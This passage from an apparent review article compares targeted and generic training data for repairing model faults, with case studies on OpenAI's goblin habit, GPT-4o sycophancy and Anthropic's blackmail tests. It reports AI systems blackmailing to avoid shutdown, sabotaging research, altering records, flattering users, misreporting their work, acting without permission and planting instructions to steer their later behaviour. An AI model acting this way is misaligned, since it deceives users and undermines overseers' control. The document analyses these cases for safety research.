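| Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

CRAFT beat random data in all eight cases, by 3.1 points on average. The lead was at least 3 points in four cases and between 0.3 and 1.4 in the other four. EvalTree beat random data by 0.7 points on average and lost to it in three cases, so a coarse diagnosis helped very little.

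Some large losses are not visible in the averages. In finance, Qwen3-8B scored 82.1% on a test of market sentiment when trained on CRAFT's data and 71.8% when trained on random data. But on questions that combine tables and text, it scored 36.5% with CRAFT's data and 48.8% with random data. A developer who mainly needed the model to answer such questions would have done better without the diagnosis.

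Results also depend heavily on how the search picks weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues tried selecting the weakest abilities from a single level of the tree, and tested this at two different levels with two models in both fields. All four finance results were at least 5 points above the random arm in the main experiment, but all four law results were below it, by up to 6.8 points. The comparison is approximate because the scores come from separate experiments, but it suggests that training on a model's measured weaknesses can be worse than training on random questions.

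CRAFT's error bars come from sampling answers several times from one trained model. They don't show how much the scores would change with another training run or a new set of 1,000 examples. The experiment on tree levels may indicate the size of this variation, since it reports CRAFT's full method again, with Qwen3-4B scoring 50.4 on law instead of 53.0. That 2.6-point difference is twice CRAFT's lead over EvalTree in the main results and almost as large as its lead over random data.

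Two more arms would make the results easier to interpret. The first is the models before fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues don't report their scores, so CRAFT may sometimes have scored higher because it harmed the model less. The second would use questions written for randomly chosen parts of CRAFT's tree, to show how much the diagnosis itself contributed. The existing random arm can't show this because it uses neither the tree nor the focus on weaknesses. When CRAFT writes questions about one ability, the writing model is also given descriptions of neighbouring abilities from the tree, which might make the data more varied.

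### Practising the weakest step in reading a chart

*LegendBench* includes the missing scores from before fine-tuning. It splits answering a question about a chart into four steps: reading the legend, matching a legend entry to the right line or bar, reading off a value, and reasoning about the result. It tests Qwen3-8B on each step, then fine-tunes it on either a random sample of chart questions or a sample of the same size that concentrates on matching and reading values. ChartQA, in the last row, is an outside benchmark with real charts. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

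| Test | Before | Random data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.0 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| Reading the legend | 75.5 | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| Matching entries to marks | 52.9 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Reading values | 43.6 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning | 47.1 | 55.1 | 52.1 |
| ChartQA | 83.8 | 82.7 | 84.3 |

Random data produced about two thirds of the overall improvement. Targeted data had its largest advantage in matching, one of the two skills it focused on, but random data improved reasoning more. This seems to be because, in a fixed budget, each extra matching example leaves less room for reasoning. On ChartQA, the random sample made the model slightly worse and the targeted sample made it slightly better. These differences are about a point or less and have no error bars, so they are weak evidence that only the targeted training carried over to real charts.

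A separate experiment in *LegendBench* did find an unwanted cue, an item's position in the legend. The questions asked where a line or bar ranked in the chart, for example by its final height. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model, was right 58% of the time when the item's legend position matched its rank and 30% of the time when it didn't. In the mismatched charts, 36% of its answers gave the legend position. The fine-tuning experiment didn't address this cue. To test a repair, researchers could train one model on charts with shuffled legends and another on the same number of charts whose legends follow the ranking.

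### Planted shortcuts and gaps in image models

In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) tested data for both kinds of fault, using images from a program that controls each feature of a scene. One task was to recognise simple shapes. In the 30,000 training images, a shape's horizontal position always revealed what it was, and only a few of the 40 possible orientations appeared. The model could therefore learn position as an unwanted cue, and it lacked practice on most orientations.

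The diagnosis starts with a set of balanced test images and measures how the model's loss varies with each feature. For feature $j$, it computes

$$F_j = \frac{\text{variation in loss between groups with different values of } j}{\text{variation in loss within those groups}}.$$

If the feature makes no difference to the average loss, $F_j$ should be about 1. A second check is for feature values that were rare or absent in training and on which the model does badly. Sarkar prescribes varied examples for a gap in the training data and, for a shortcut, pairs of images that differ only in the cue, with a penalty if the model represents the two images differently.

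The diagnosis identified both planted faults, but the evidence for the shortcut was much weaker, with an $F$ of only 2.1 for horizontal position compared with 45.9 for orientation. The low value reflects a weakness of the measure. If a model looks only at position, and three shapes are equally common at every position in the test images, the model will be right about a third of the time wherever the shape is, so its average loss will barely depend on position. Seeing the shortcut clearly requires looking at shape and position together.

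Sarkar then gave each repair method 3,000 new images. The targeted set had 2,000 images with varied orientations and 500 pairs in which the two images differed in position. Two other methods used generic images from the full balanced range of shapes, positions and orientations.

| Added images | Shapes recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Targeted, with the penalty | 75.1% |
| Targeted, without the penalty | 79.0% |
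| Random | 82.4% |
| Random variation of every feature (domain randomization) | 85.1% |

Targeted data helped a lot, but both generic arms did better. In a second task, outlining objects in a scene, both generic arms reached a perfect score with 100 new scenes, and the targeted arm came within a tenth of a percentage point of that.

Sarkar treats the generic arms as ideal references because they draw on balanced data, but this isn't fair when balanced data is easy to get. The targeted method needs the same image generator, and a developer who has one can vary every feature without diagnosing anything. Random images from this generator break the link between shape and position and also fill the gap in orientations. According to the cue-balance arithmetic, more images from the original biased source would do neither, but no arm of the experiment tests this. A diagnosis should be more useful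 when a developer can't produce balanced data, as is usually the case with text.

In the scene task, the penalty made the model less dependent on the background, but $F$ for the camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that the model shifted its reliance from one irrelevant feature to another. The rise may exaggerate the problem. By then the model was making very few errors, and because $F$ is a ratio, even a tiny difference in loss between camera angles can produce a high $F$ if the loss varies little within each group.

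### The comparisons side by side

Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOmnia*, tested targeted data without comparing it with generic data. They turned an AI agent's failures into written requirements for new training tasks. One round of training on data from 804 such tasks raised the agent's score on the diagnostic benchmark from 37.1% to 38.5%, or about nine more tasks out of 644. Its average on three outside benchmarks rose by 0.9 points. The new tasks matched the subjects of the failures more closely than the original training data did. But without a run on 804 ordinary tasks for comparison, the improvement could be due to extra training rather than targeting. A change of nine tasks could also be chance.

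In the table, the gain is the targeted arm's advantage over the generic arm in percentage points, unless stated otherwise.

| Study | Targeted data | Generic arm of equal size | Gain | Losses and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues, BERT on reviews | 1,700 edits in a set of 3,400 | Ordinary reviews | 3.6 to 5.1 on outside datasets | 1.7 lower on ordinary film reviews |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,600 edits in a set of 8,300 | Ordinary sentence pairs | None on MNLI | Less accurate on the negation test |
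| Joshi and He, SNLI | Half edits in a set of 1,400 (edit-type tests) | Ordinary sentence pairs | On MNLI, only in sets below about 2,000 | Stronger negation cue |
| Howard and colleagues | 2,203 rewrites in a set of 8,173 | Ordinary sentences | 0.1 to 1.5 on outside datasets | 0.3 to 0.4 lower on ordinary film reviews |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1,000 examples | Random questions in the same field | 0.3 to 8.4 on field averages | Up to 12.3 lower on single benchmarks |
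| *LegendBench* | Same budget in both arms | Random chart questions | 3.2 overall | 3.0 lower on reasoning |
| Sarkar, shapes | 3,000 images | Random balanced images | 3.4 to 6.1 worse, without the penalty | The penalty lowered accuracy further |
| Jiang and colleagues | 804 tasks | None | 1.4 over the earlier model | Some detailed scores fell |

None of these budgets includes the cost of the diagnosis. For each model, CRAFT requires answers to several hundred questions per field and a judge's verdict on about 10,000 criteria. A developer could instead spend that money on more random examples, which might eliminate CRAFT's smaller leads. But the tree of abilities is reusable, so diagnosing another model costs less than diagnosing the first.

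Targeted data did clearly worse than generic data in only one comparison, where the generic arm removed the planted faults by design. The results for edited text are mixed, and the workers in those studies had no diagnosis of a particular model to follow. None of these studies diagnosed a cue in a language model and then compared counterexamples to that cue with the same number of ordinary examples. A developer whose model has a fault like Haiku's would most want to see that comparison.

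### When benign fine-tuning is enough

Some faults may not need a targeted repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that further fine-tuning on a small amount of benign data could reverse emergent misalignment, even if the data was unrelated to alignment. The paper calls this emergent re-alignment.

A generic remedy can therefore work for this fault. The developer has to notice that the model is misaligned, but doesn't have to trace the bad examples or find out what they taught. The paper suggests why, because it found that bad training data in many subjects activate the same "misaligned persona" features inside the model. If the model's ordinary persona is still intact, many kinds of harmless example might bring it back. Rosser and Lee saw something similar when fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out an assistant's habits in unrelated conversations.

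Generic data seems less promising for a fault that depends on a cue, since ordinary examples may not contradict what the model learned about the cue. Tülu 3's unintended habits, for example, generally persisted through all its later training. A generic repair might also look more complete than it is. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, it will pass tests that omit the phrase both before and after the repair.

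Generic data can also carry the fault, as the teacher's ordinary answers did in Conmy's experiment on Chinese censorship. Further training on those answers would be a poor remedy, even if they looked harmless. Choosing benign data therefore requires some knowledge of where the fault came from, though not a full diagnosis.

A diagnosis can still help a developer who chooses the generic remedy. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a feature, representing a toxic persona, that distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones. It sometimes showed that a training procedure would cause misalignment before the misalignment appeared in the model's sampled answers. After fine-tuning on benign data, a developer could test the model's answers and also check whether this feature had returned to its normal level.

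## What developers report from deployed models

Companies rarely publish retraining experiments on the models they sell, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they investigated and repaired several faults in their own. Their accounts include internal figures, such as how often ChatGPT uses a particular word, as well as how long a diagnosis took and what the developer did in the meantime.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

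OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model spoke to them in an oddly familiar way, so OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The levels did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

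The second investigation had four steps:

1. OpenAI compared different parts of ChatGPT's traffic. The "Nerdy" personality, the source of two thirds of the goblins, had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.
2. With help from Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared responses to the same training task with and without creature words. This exposed the Nerdy reward's preference for creature words.
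3. OpenAI tracked creature words over the course of training and saw them spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.
4. A search of the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as goblins and gremlins. Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.

All four steps are observational. The Nerdy prompt tells the model to be playful, and people who choose that personality may ask different questions, so the first comparison doesn't show that training was the cause. The second is stronger because it holds the task fixed. However, a response that mentions goblins is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Training would make goblins more common whether the reward favours creature words themselves or playfulness in general, but the repair depends on which it favours. If it favours playfulness in general, a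 developer could keep the reward and subtract a penalty for creature words.

The third step is OpenAI's evidence that the habit spread. If goblins appeared in 10% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of others, and both rates doubled during training, the Nerdy reward could have caused both increases, but so could creature words in the supervised data. OpenAI could separate these explanations by training two models from the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and comparing them under ordinary prompts. It doesn't report doing so. Researchers have planted goblin habits in small models, and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt to generate the examples, but this method teaches the habit through imitation rather than a reward.

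OpenAI came closest to an intervention when it retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4's responses, so the personality had been producing many of them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses out of the comparison, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. This doesn't prove that the reward started the habit, because the two models differ in many other ways.

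OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may also be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blogger, found mentions of goblins and gremlins in personal chats going back to GPT-4o. One person's chat history is weak evidence, but if it is representative, the reward amplified a habit the models already had, and removing the reward would only return them to that earlier level.

People outside OpenAI had little chance of finding the cause. Shortly before OpenAI explained the cause, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* described a test of five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, using short prompts repeated ten times each. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* took these results as evidence against a training artifact and leaned towards explaining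 the behavior as a state that coding personas sometimes bring out. But the habit was using creatures as metaphors, and asking for an animal's name doesn't test that. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also mentions that LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, had already confirmed the pattern from its own traffic.

### A repair that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that Codex sends with every request. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction tells the model not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.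 Slashdot reported that it appears twice in the prompt for GPT-5.5 but not in the prompts for earlier models.

An instruction like this takes effect without retraining, but only in products that include it. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the instruction, so anyone could measure how much it helps by giving both versions the same tasks. That comparison would not measure the effect of the changes to the reward and the data, which only affect later models.

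There is little public evidence on whether those later models kept the habit. OpenAI's account dates from April 2026 and gives no figures for a model trained after the repair. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed evidence on eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. The complaints they collected about Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations, so goblins may no longer stand out, but a handful of user reports can't establish how often the model mentions them.

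Wu and colleagues suggest measuring both how often a verbal habit occurs and how often it is out of place. Suppose 12 of 1,000 responses mention goblins, and 9 of those are about a fantasy game. The habit's incidence is 1.2%, and its unwarranted incidence is 0.3%. Running the same prompts through GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and a later model would show whether the unwarranted mentions had gone, but not which change removed them, since OpenAI corrected the reward, filtered the data and dropped the personality. A word filter might have been enough for a habit this easy to spot, or it might have had little effect while the original reward was still in use.

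### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

Anthropic's best-known case began with a fictional test. An AI agent with access to a company's email learns that an employee plans to shut it down, and that the same employee is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The technical version, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considers three explanations:

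- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was accidentally rewarding such behaviour.
- The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training for new capabilities.
- Neither kind of training taught it. Safety training had a gap, and in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in stories.

Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation is largely right. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the alignment data was ordinary chats, whereas the test required the model to use tools and act on its own.

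Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off. This is evidence against the explanation that the alignment training was rewarding blackmail, since the rate should then have risen. The run is a much weaker test of the second explanation, that the rest of the training was responsible, because it concentrated on alignment data.

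Further evidence comes from a counterfactual test in which the researchers changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high under its own name. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped a character called Claude and that the model behaved worse when playing a different character.

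Finally, Kutasov and colleagues tried to change what the model expected of AIs. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chats. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. It misbehaved considerably less than a model that had skipped the stories. This shows that such stories help, but they might help whatever caused the misbehavior. A third model trained on 14 million tokens of unrelated fiction would have shown how much the well-behaved AIs mattered. The researchers suspect that the model learned its original expectations from science fiction, but testing this directly would mean pretraining a model without science fiction.

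### Practising the test or giving advice

Anthropic first tried to repair the model by training it on scenarios like those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept the responses in which the AI declined to act unethically. This is close to training a model on its observed failures, a condition that most academic comparisons leave out.

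The result was poor, so the developers tried to improve the responses by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The responses now explained the ethical reasons for declining.

In the most efficient dataset, by contrast, the user rather than the AI faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI has no tools. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

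| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, where the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 0–1% |

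The advice data therefore matched the largest set of test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens. But the two sets differ in more than their subject, because Claude also rewrote every response in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no added data. Kutasov and colleagues don't describe a similar rewrite for the test-like scenarios. Rewriting those responses in the same way would show how much of the 28-fold difference comes from the change of subject.

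Anthropic also tested the models with a broader automated assessment that covers many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice data had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not improve the results, even when it nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the original tests. The same problem appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

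This affects how to read Anthropic's main claim of success, that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was the other released model trained on scenarios resembling the test, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the later models' scores are more informative.

### How much the cause guided the remedy

If the problem was a lack of tool-use examples in safety training, the obvious repair is to add some, and Anthropic found that this helps. During reinforcement learning, its researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chats containing harmful requests, though the model had no reason to use the tools. The model then improved faster on the misalignment tests, by a small but significant amount.

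But the gap in tool use can't be the whole explanation. Thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in nearly the same situation as the test lowered the rate by only 7 percentage points, while a small set of chats without autonomous action almost eliminated the behaviour. The other part of the diagnosis, that the model was falling back on its idea of how AIs behave, explains this better. Training on good advice can change the model's idea of its own character, which could affect what it does as an agent.

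This broader diagnosis guided one remedy. Kutasov and colleagues expected training on documents to work better than training on more chats at changing what the model had learned from documents in pretraining. They trained on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only the blackmail test and come from models with different earlier training, so they aren't comparable with the table. The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

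The researchers found the advice data by looking for training data that would improve the test results without resembling the test. They call trying many versions of a dataset one of the most important parts of the work. Nobody identified a cue in the blackmail scenario or traced the behaviour to particular training examples, so the case is better evidence for broad, carefully written training data than for narrow diagnosis. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what makes the stories work, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. A useful control would be 3 million tokens of advice on tax or gardening, written and revised with equal care.

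Broad training has not removed every fault of this type. In summer 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up that looked for harmful behaviour in a wider range of simulated workplaces. It describes four other kinds of failure, including agents altering records or hiding a code change.

Anthropic says it now has a standard procedure for such problems. Its researchers propose a cause, test it, look for a remedy that also works on a separate evaluation, and then apply the remedy to a full training run. If they suspect a particular reinforcement learning environment, for instance, they train with and without it. OpenAI's account of the goblins does not include such an experiment.

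### Rolling back an update to GPT-4o

A developer can sometimes fix a problem without knowing its cause, by restoring the previous version of the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and that by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

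The likely cause was a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI had tried to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, among other things. One change added a reward based on whether users gave a response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, since people often prefer agreement. Wu and colleagues cite research on earlier chat models in which responses that matched a user's opinion tended to get higher ratings.

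OpenAI called this an early assessment. Comparing the models from before and after the update gives good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem, but it doesn't identify which part was responsible. Even if the update had made only three changes, testing every combination would require eight models, two of which OpenAI already had. A simpler test would need only one more model, trained with every change except the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI doesn't report training one.

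The tests before launch had missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and went ahead. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, OpenAI promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the longer one, it promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if other measurements looked good.

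OpenAI later took this approach with an entire model when, in September 2026, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Citing a *Wall Street Journal* article, Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission.

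Cancelling or rolling back a model also gives up its improvements, and it requires an earlier version without the fault. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o and began restoring it three days after the release was complete. Rollback was harder for the goblin habit, which had increased gradually over several models. About four months passed between OpenAI's first measurement and the retirement of the Nerdy personality, and during that time the habit got into the training data for GPT-5.5. An earlier diagnosis could have kept the habit out of that model, even if the eventual repair had been the same.

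Companies also choose which investigations to publish, and solved cases make better stories than unsolved ones, so the published cases can't show how often a search for the cause fails. OpenAI may be starting to change this. In September 2026 it said it would report misaligned behaviour whether or not it had fully explained or fixed it, according to Pearl (2026) in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*. The first six reports include 27 cases in which an unreleased model, while summarising its work on a long task, slipped in instructions to manipulate its own later behaviour.
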